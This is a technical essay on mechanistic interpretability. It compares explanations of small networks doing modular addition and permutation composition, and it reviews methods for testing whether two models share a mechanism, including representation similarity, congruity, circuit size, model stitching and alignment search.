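These results cover only networks with nearly perfect circles in their embeddings. Those networks made up 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like a line or a Lissajous curve, which is a combination of sine waves. The circle test may also reject periodic solutions, because principal components can mix two circles of similar size. Still, "robust regularity" is a strong phrase when two thirds of the accurate one-layer transformers failed the test and nobody has shown that all of them use waves.

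### One family with adjustable phases

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from a "simple neuron". Write $\theta_a$ for the angle $2\pi fa/p$ at the neuron's frequency $f$. Before the ReLU, the neuron computes

$$\cos(\theta_a-\phi)+\cos(\theta_b-\psi),$$

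and it contributes to the logit of $c$ in proportion to $\cos(\theta_c-\phi-\psi)$. The phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the angles to which it responds most strongly. McCracken and colleagues fitted neurons of this kind to the first layer of many MLPs and transformers, including Zhong and colleagues' architectures. Replacing the real neurons with the fitted ones usually left accuracy at 100%. Deeper layers of transformers also needed terms in $a+b$.

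Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) show in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the inputs to the ReLU fill a disc if $\phi=\psi$ in every neuron, as in the pizza algorithm, and form a torus in four dimensions if the phases are independent. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock model, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in one frequency's neurons, and the shape was a disc. The torus appeared in a different network, which has no attention and feeds the two embeddings side by side into an MLP.

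The phases also determine the logits. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats the MLP in a pizza network as computing a numerical integral, and the same idea works for simple neurons in general. If $\phi=\psi$ and the phases are spread evenly around the circle, averaging over the neurons gives

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta_a-\phi)+\cos(\theta_b-\phi)\big)\cos(\theta_c-2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3\pi}\Big|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c),$$

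which is the pizza formula. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ vary independently, the average is a constant times $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, the clock formula. So a network can produce clock logits without multiplying anything in its attention layer. That fits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding that the side-by-side network has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, the clock's signature.

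I find this the best argument for the unified view, because it explains the old measurements instead of dismissing them. It also shows that the two solutions are the ends of a range. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and conclude that networks with constant and learned attention implement the same algorithm. Their own comparison is less clear. They measured the distance between the distributions of several properties over hundreds of trained networks, using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions:

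| Property | Constant and learned attention | Learned attention and side-by-side MLP | Constant attention and MLP on summed embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate a neuron most | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.27 |

They chose the scale of the measure separately for each comparison, so the values are only roughly comparable. Still, 0.78 is a large difference, and they label it "very strong". Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always identifies a single network's type of attention, but gradient symmetricity clearly separates the two groups. Learned attention seems to make the phases less equal and add some multiplication, without producing the pure clock.

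Whether the networks share a mechanism therefore depends on what is compared. Networks with learned attention belong with constant-attention networks when compared by the shape of their neurons' inputs, but many of them lie between the pizza and the side-by-side network when compared by their logits. The coarser descriptions sort the networks by different properties, so they don't simply merge the finer groups.

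### Does the abstraction still exclude anything?

McCracken and colleagues call their common algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem modulo 91 into one modulo 7 and one modulo 13. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the answer is the number that both cosets contain. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues define an "approximate coset" as a run of numbers $c-k_1d,\dots,c,\dots,c+k_2d$ with step $d$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ can be anything from 1 to the modulus $n$.

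The definition allows a run to cover the entire group, which weakens the claim that a neuron is active on an approximate coset containing the answer. For example, a simple neuron with both phases at zero receives $-0.985+1=0.015$ from inputs at 170° and 0°. It is slightly active, although the answer lies at 170°, almost opposite the answer that activates it most. Over all inputs, the neuron is active for almost every possible answer. Stating where it is most active would be more informative.

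The definition does exclude irregular sets. For $n=59$, fewer than 100,000 of the roughly $6\times10^{17}$ possible sets of numbers are approximate cosets, so a neuron that was active on an arbitrary set would almost certainly not meet the definition. The template also excludes lookup tables and networks that add on a number line and subtract $n$ when the sum is too large.

It even excludes some trained networks, if one takes it literally. The template calls for a number of frequencies that grows with $\log n$. McCracken and colleagues prove that $m$ random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

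$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of $n=113$, and eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies. But MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

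The link to the theorem itself is weaker. For $n=66$, the networks disproportionately learned frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which the clock and pizza formulas alone do not predict. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that fit no exact coset, whereas the theorem needs several exact subproblems that together determine the answer. The logarithmic bound doesn't show that the networks use remainders either, since its proof only adds up cosine waves. Saying that the networks use a few frequencies whose waves peak together at the answer describes the evidence just as well, and Nanda and colleagues had already explained the use of several frequencies that way.

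The template is also of limited use for comparing trained networks. It assigns nearly all of them to one class, so unlike the phases, it can't be used to predict which pairs a damaged pizza network will get wrong.

### Two explanations of networks that compose permutations

Researchers gave much the same type of explanation for different modular addition networks, but two groups who studied the same architecture on the same permutation tasks explained it differently. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five items and must output their composition, which means applying the right-hand permutation first and then the left-hand one.

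Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain the networks through group representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing permutations. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives candidate $c$ the logit

$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

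where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is largest when $c=ab$. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One was the "sign", which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number, and the other was the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Removing the standard part of $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

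Across 50 seeds, most networks learned two representations, usually these two, but some learned different ones or more than two. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which they share one solution. Unlike the choice of frequencies for a prime modulus, the choice of representations is more than a matter of labels, because no relabelling of the permutations of five items that preserves composition turns one representation into another.

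Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and "came to completely different conclusions". In their account, neurons test for membership of cosets. One example neuron helps determine whether the composition moves item 5 to position 1. Suppose the right permutation moves item 5 to position $j$, and the left permutation moves whatever is in position $j'$ to position 1. The composition then moves item 5 to position 1 exactly when $j=j'$. The weights in their example give the neuron an input of $2(j-j')$, which is zero only in that case. Because the ReLU also turns negative inputs into zero, a second neuron with the opposite sign is needed, and the two both output zero only when the condition holds. There are 25 such conditions, one for each pair of item and position, and knowing which ones hold identifies the composed permutation.

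The two accounts conflict much less than they seem to, because the standard representation and an idealised coset network rank candidate answers in the same order, with the same gaps between scores. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of items that $c$ and $ab$ put in the same position, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2. In the idealised coset network, each condition that fails counts against the candidates that satisfy it. A candidate therefore loses one point for every item in the wrong position, so a swap loses two.

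Their subspaces match as well. The 25 yes-or-no conditions span 17 dimensions, 16 for the entries of the standard representation and one for a constant. The ablation that raised the loss to 7.55 would damage a coset network in exactly the same way. The ablation is good evidence that the network uses this subspace, but it can't show how the network computes what is in it.

The inputs to individual neurons can help distinguish the coset account from the representation account. Matrix multiplication doesn't restrict which mixture of matrix entries a neuron reads, so its input could take many values. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few values and were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. This favours cosets as a description of the neurons, but it doesn't refute representations as a description of the subspace and the logits. McCracken and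 colleagues do say that it refutes the claim that all such networks use Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm. Representations also apply to the cyclic group of 113 numbers, which has no useful cosets because 113 is prime.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies a stricter test, in which an explanation must yield a proof about the network. For the coset account, a program takes the trained weights and a list of subgroups, replaces the weights with their averages over the cosets, and calculates an accuracy that the original network is guaranteed to reach. If computing the guarantee takes less work than testing every input, the explanation must have captured some real regularity. For 120 permutations, the program needed roughly a hundredth of that work, but it produced no useful guarantee, even for simplified networks without bias terms.

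That shows that "constant on cosets" leaves out something a proof would need, a gap that can go unnoticed in a verbal explanation. The coset account could still be right, because the deviations from the averages may be harmless in practice but too large for a worst-case proof.

### What carries over to language models

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites two studies that observed similar waves, called Fourier features, in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. This is evidence that small networks and language models share a kind of representation. But the clock and pizza algorithms both start from circles, so finding circles in a language model does not establish how it adds.

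The method for telling solutions apart in small networks carries over to language models better than the solutions themselves. Zhong and colleagues distinguished two perfectly accurate networks by comparing their confidence on different inputs. Researchers could do the same for any two algorithms proposed for a language model, if the algorithms predict different logits or different responses to an intervention. The permutation networks show that a successful ablation may not favour either explanation.

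The distinction between a family of solutions and a single solution is also useful for language models, but harder to apply. When the modulus is prime, we know from symmetry that the choice of frequency is arbitrary. Words differ in meaning and in how often they occur, so we can't use such a symmetry to decide which differences between two language models to ignore. Retraining a model can show which properties vary, but not whether they matter to the algorithm.

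Language models differ from these small networks mainly in that nobody has a list of the algorithms they might use. Even with simple tasks and exhaustive testing, researchers at first missed the Pizza algorithm, and tiny Boolean networks can have thousands of valid explanations. A high score for the three-step account of IOI in a language model shows that the account is compatible with the interventions tried so far, but it can't rule out alternatives that nobody has thought of.

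## What tests can establish that two models share a mechanism?

Researchers can compare two models without listing every algorithm the models might use. The table gives five kinds of test, in rough order of how much they require.

| Test | What the two models must do | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal behaviour | give the same answers, ideally with the same confidence | almost nothing about mechanism | something differs, perhaps only the strength of a signal |
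| Structural overlap | use corresponding heads, features or edges after matching | similar parts take part | little, unless repeated extractions from one model agree better |
| Similar representations | treat the same inputs as similar | they hold similar information | they encode the inputs differently, by this measure |
| Exchange of parts | work with each other's activity, through a fitted map | the activity has the same effect in both, if the map is too limited to do the work itself | the information lies elsewhere, has another format or has another use |
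| Common causal model | respond to interchange interventions as one algorithm predicts | the algorithm is compatible with both | at least one model doesn't follow it at the tested site |

Even identical behaviour is weak evidence that two models share a mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks of noisy binary units. In one, the units feed back into each other. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before. After a set delay, both networks turn inputs into outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of trials that record only the input and the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

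### Similar representations

Measures such as CKA compare models without matching their individual parts, but their scores can be high by chance in wide models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that depth raises the scores further, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which for two 12-layer models is the best of 144.

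Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its activity on one sentence is paired with the other model's activity on a different sentence. The whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, is then repeated for each of about 200 shuffles. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and the measure has a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\Big).$$

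Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. The correction reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for a measure that only counts shared nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The chance level of that measure is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024, regardless of width.

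The shuffled baseline is too easy to beat for a claim about mechanism, because it represents models with no relation, and any two language models given the same sentence will be related to some degree. In IOI, each model will represent sentences from the same template similarly, so the baseline should at least shuffle sentences only within templates.

Two models can also hold similar information but use it differently. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained recurrent networks and small transformers to read up to 20 symbols and then output the same number of responses. The recurrent networks keep a running count in their hidden state, while the transformers recompute the number at every step. Their hidden states were more similar under CKA than this difference would suggest, but moving activity between the two kinds of network mostly failed to transfer the count.

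### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, want to determine whether two models have the same explanation without first finding it. They call a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation fits it. Two explanations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Their algorithm, called congruity, compares samples of implementations:

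1. Make variants of models A and B that should keep their mechanisms, by altering components that don't matter for the task.
2. Draw two variants of A, $a$ and $a^*$, and two of B, $b$ and $b^*$.
3. Record their hidden activity on the task. The distance between two variants is the error left when a linear map predicts the activity of each from the other.
4. Give one point if $a$ is at least as close to $a^*$ as to $b$, and another if $b$ is at least as close to $b^*$ as to $a$.
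5. Repeat $n$ times, add up the points $s$, and compute

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \Big|\frac{s}{n}-1\Big|.$$

If A and B share a mechanism, a variant of B should be as close to $a$ as another variant of A is. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If variants always lie closer to their own model, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

The formula can also give a perfect score to two models that are easy to tell apart. Suppose A's variants are nearly identical, B's vary widely, and the distance between A and B falls in between. The first comparison then always adds a point and the second never does, so $s/n$ is exactly 1. Reporting the two rates separately would reveal this. With few repetitions, even two identical sets of variants would average below 1, at about 0.8 over ten rounds.

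Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known solutions, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six solutions as transformers. Four sort the list and then apply different checks, such as whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one directly and the other by counting how many elements are smaller than each one. For each solution, they trained 100 networks, with 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, to respond to interchange interventions as the program predicts. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

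Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between the sorting and counting families. The 0.43 seems to include each sorting solution's comparison with itself. If those four self-comparisons score close to 1, the average between different sorting solutions is only about 0.24. An intermediate value makes sense for solutions that share their first step. The calibration is good evidence that congruity can separate mechanisms in networks that behave almost identically.

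They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Earlier studies, including one by Tigges and colleagues, had found similar circuits within each family but different ones between them. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two unexplained exceptions were Pythia-160M, which was more congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M, which was more congruent with GPT-2 small.

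The result fits the earlier findings, but models within each family also share training text, tokeniser and architecture, any of which could make their representations similar. An easy control would be to repeat the comparison on ordinary text. If the models formed the same two families, the grouping would not be specific to IOI.

Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on syntax, but not for articles or prepositions. Since both tasks run in the same network, some of this congruity may come from the network rather than from shared computation.

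### How much does congruity depend on the circuit?

For IOI, Sun and Toneva made variants by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside a previously found circuit with their outputs on a prompt in which the two names were swapped. They did not train new networks, so the calibration supports the comparison of variants but not this way of making them.

Congruity depends heavily on how much patching the unused heads changes the hidden activity. Variants of one model have the same weights and axes, so if patching barely changes the activity, every other model will look distant, and congruity will be near zero for any pair. If patching changes the activity a lot, even a model with a different mechanism may look close. A stricter cut-off makes the circuit smaller and leaves more heads to patch, so it would probably raise congruity. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of interventions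 determines the level at which they compare the models.

The method needs only some components that the model can do without, so the circuit doesn't have to be minimal. It tolerates wrongly including a head in the circuit, because that head stays unchanged. Wrongly leaving out a head is worse, since patching it can change the mechanism. This error is most likely with redundant heads, which look unimportant when tested one at a time.

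Each variant should still perform the task, and researchers should repeat the comparison with circuits extracted using other data samples, ablations and cut-offs. Sun and Toneva used one circuit per model, so we don't know how much their figures of 0.13 and 0.73 would change with other circuits.

Their theory shows when similar representations are good evidence of equivalence. Let $\kappa_A$ and $\kappa_B$ be the largest distances between two implementations of each explanation, and let $e$ stand for several error terms. Under their assumptions,

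$$d_{\text{explanations}} \le d_{\text{representations}} + \kappa_A + \kappa_B + e.$$

A vague explanation such as "uses its layers" fits very different networks, so $\kappa$ is large and the bound guarantees little, no matter how similar the representations are. A second result, a lower bound, shows that if the representations differ by more than the error terms allow, the explanations must differ too.

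### Is a difference in size a difference in mechanism?

He and colleagues compare models by the number of components needed to change the answer. For a set $S$ of heads, let $\mu_S$ be the share of interchange interventions on $S$ that produce the predicted answer. They define circuit size as

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\},$$

the size of the smallest set whose success rate exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The rest of the model runs normally, so this set is not a circuit in the sense used so far. It only needs to carry enough information to decide the answer.

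He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units to track whether a sequence had contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At $\tau=0.9$, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

They also tested six versions of GPT-2 small on IOI: OpenAI's original and five that another group had trained from different seeds. Accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.8%. The source and base prompts differed only in which name was repeated, and the intervention replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last token. The sizes at 0.95 below follow from their success rates for sets drawn from the 14 most influential heads.

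| Model | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 0.9 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 | 2 |

Whether the five seed models need different numbers of heads depends on the threshold. All five need two at 0.9 and three at 0.98, but at 0.95 some need two and others three. At that threshold, one model also went from needing two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%. These differences are poor evidence that the models use different mechanisms.

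GPT-2 small differs more clearly, because its best pair succeeds less than half of the time. But it could still use the same algorithm, since its three heads are all S-Inhibition Heads, and two strong heads in another model could send the same signal as three weaker ones. The heads' roles may differ, though, because each seed model pairs a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, where GPT-2 small has its Name Movers. Testing what these heads do would be more informative than counting them.

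### What does a claim about size cost?

A claim is expensive to establish when the success rate is close to the threshold. If the best set has a success rate of $\tau+\Delta$, a test with error rate $\alpha$ needs on average at least about

$$\frac{2\tau(1-\tau)\ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

interventions. Halving the gap therefore makes the test four times as expensive. With $\tau=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the minimum is about 1,300 interventions for a gap of two percentage points and over 21,000 for half a point. In practice, He and colleagues' method needed a median of 391 for seed 81 and 93,916 for GPT-2 small.

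Researchers often measure the success rate on a fixed set of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. When the best set was half a point below the threshold, this check led to a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of three points, so a half-point shortfall is easy to miss. The method from He and colleagues made no such false claim in 3,600 tests.

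They next applied it to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on IOI, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they registered a claim that at most $k$ heads suffice and predicted how many interventions the test would take. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. The success rate is high partly because they registered only claims that a pilot on separate prompts had supported.

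One successful set is enough to show that "at most $k$ heads suffice", but showing that "no fewer suffice" requires ruling out every smaller set. Two failures are enough to rule out most sets, because a set with a 90% success rate would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, but there are many sets to test. On multiple-choice questions in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, He and colleagues needed 160 interventions to show that three heads suffice, and 112,560 to test each of the 56,280 pairs twice and rule them all out.

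Comparing the sizes of two mechanisms requires showing, for each model, that a set of heads suffices and that no smaller set does. If three heads suffice in one model and two in another, two might also suffice in the first. He et al. found the exact minimum size at a threshold of $\tau=0.9$ in six of 16 combinations of model and task. For capital cities, it was two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in those with 0.5 and 3 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also needed one head fewer than the others at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, so the difference doesn't depend on a single threshold. It shows that this model concentrates the information in fewer heads, so the models differ at the level of nodes but not necessarily in their algorithm.

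### Exchanging activity through a learned map

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activity. A researcher runs the first $i$ layers of network $f$, converts the result with a map $T$, and feeds it into the layers of network $g$ after layer $j$:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Only $T$ is trained. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that stitching is a better way to compare representations than measures such as CKA. It reports successful stitches between networks with different initial weights, training data and even tasks, using maps with very low capacity.

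Later results were less encouraging. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could stitch a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. An early layer doesn't normally receive such processed information, so they suspect the stitching map produces activity that differs from the layer's normal input but happens to give the right answers.

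Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks known to use different information. One recognised handwritten digits in greyscale, and the other recognised patches of plain colour. With a map trained on the colour patches, the stitched network classified colours with 100% accuracy, although the digit network had never learned to use colour. Random clusters of numbers, one for each class, also worked in place of a sending network's activity.

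Linear algebra explains why this is possible. Suppose the sender's activity forms ten clusters with centres $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$, and activity $t_i$ makes the receiver give answer $i$. If the centres are linearly independent, there is a matrix $W$ with

$$Wc_i=t_i \quad\text{for all ten classes.}$$

The stitch can then succeed whatever the clusters represent, because the map itself pairs colours with digits. A successful stitch may show only that the sender separates the classes, and a stitch may fail only because training didn't find a good map.

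*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) recommends a map flexible enough to align the representations but not so flexible that the stitched network can do more than its two halves. As the digit example shows, even a linear map can be too flexible when training rewards only correct answers. Researchers can instead fit the map to the receiver's own activity, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares this method with training the map on the task. They should also repeat the fit, because *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that random variation in training the map makes the result less stable.

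Model alignment search limits the exchange further. Grant gives each model $i$ a rotation $Q_i$, which may also rescale the activity, and exchanges only a few coordinates, selected by $D$:

$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big).$$

One test uses rotations to transfer part of one model's activity into another model, which keeps the rest of its own activity. The same rotations must work in both directions and for swaps within each model, and the reported score is the score for the worst direction. In a counting task, activity from a model that has read five symbols should make the receiving model produce five responses, even if the receiving model has read only two.

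Recurrent networks from different seeds passed this test with a subspace of about four dimensions, while stitching was almost perfect with only two. Grant explains that stitching replaces the whole state, so the map needs to produce only one suitable state for each answer. The map can also use parts of the sender's activity that the sender does not use.

Grant also compared networks trained to repeat a number, round it to a multiple of three, or give its remainder after division by four. Distributed alignment search found a number variable in each network, but exchanging it between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. Two networks can therefore have the same variable in their causal models but encode it too differently for a rotation to map one encoding onto the other. The networks were small, with only a few seeds per task, so the result mainly shows that the test can distinguish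 a shared variable from a shared encoding.

### One causal model in two networks

Distributed alignment search (Geiger and colleagues) can test whether each of two models follows a proposed algorithm. But almost any network can pass if the map between its activations and the algorithm's variables is flexible enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation can give false passes. As in the dormant-pathway example, the map links one direction, along which inputs differ, to another, which changes the output, even if the model never uses the first to control the second.

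They demonstrated this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their map was a rotation followed by a free linear map of just two coordinates. With it, they found a subspace in Pythia-1B where swapping the subject's gender strongly changed the preferred verb form.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, in which the model carries a one when the last digits sum to at least ten. Moving "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted map usually produced such changes. But when they removed the fitted two-dimensional subspace, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that backup components could explain the small drop.

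The geometry also suggests that the test can pass when it should not. Sums with a carry separate from sums without one along one direction in the subspace, but the output changes along a perpendicular direction. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, prompts lie in the regions that produce their own answers.

False passes are especially troublesome when comparing models. Any two competent models are likely to distinguish sums with a carry from those without one, and both may have a direction that changes the answer by ten, so both could pass the carry test without using a carry variable. A pass in both models is good evidence that they share a mechanism only if the same kind of map fails on rules that the models don't follow.

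### A protocol for one pair

Suppose we want to test whether the GPT-2-type models with seeds 81 and 343 solve IOI in the same way, by encoding the position of the repeated name and using it to steer later heads' attention away from that name.

Two control pairs make the results easier to interpret. The first is seed 81 and a copy with its attention heads and residual-stream coordinates reordered, which has the same mechanism by construction. The second pair is known to differ. It consists of a copy of seed 81 fine-tuned to choose the name by the object ("drink" means the first name and "book" the second) and a copy of seed 343 fine-tuned to choose only by which name is repeated. These two models give the same answers on prompts where the cues agree, and prompts where the cues conflict can confirm that their rules differ.

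1. Divide the prompts into sets for fitting, choosing settings and final scoring. Use both name orders and keep some templates only for the final scores.
2. Compare the logit differences prompt by prompt, since equal accuracy can hide differences in confidence.
3. Extract a circuit from each model at least 20 times with new data samples and extractor seeds, and repeat with another corruption and ablation. Agreement within each model shows how much agreement to expect between models.
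4. Match heads by their activity on the fitting prompts, then measure overlap on other prompts. For the chance level, put random circuits with the same number of heads per layer through the same matching. Test the matched heads' roles separately in each model.
5. Transfer the circuits in both directions by running the matching heads of one model's circuit in the other, with realistic activity on ablated connections.
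6. Compare representations against shuffles within templates. Compute congruity with variants from several of the circuits in step 3, and report its two comparison rates separately.
7. Fit a subspace for the repeated name's position in each model, with as few dimensions as possible. Check what happens when it is ablated, and compare swapping it with swapping the whole state. Try the same search on a model with random weights and on a nonsense rule, such as choosing the name by the place. If either passes, restrict the map further.
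8. Exchange the subspaces in both directions, repeat the fit from several seeds, and report the worse direction. Include swaps that change only the repeated name and swaps that change only the object.

In step 8, half of the swaps should change the answer and half should leave it unchanged, so that the score is 50% if swapping has no effect. Suppose the score is 96% for the reordered copy, 55% for the pair known to differ and 90% for the pair under study, with little variation between repeats. These scores would support the claim that both models use the same position variable at that site, even if their edge lists have little in common.

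If the pair known to differ also scored 90%, the exchange would not distinguish the two rules. The site may come after both models have chosen the first or second name, so the researcher should try an earlier layer. If the exchange worked from seed 81 to seed 343 but not in reverse, seed 81 might depend on information that seed 343 stores elsewhere. The researcher could test this by moving the site or adding a dimension, but would have to repeat the same controls with the new setting.
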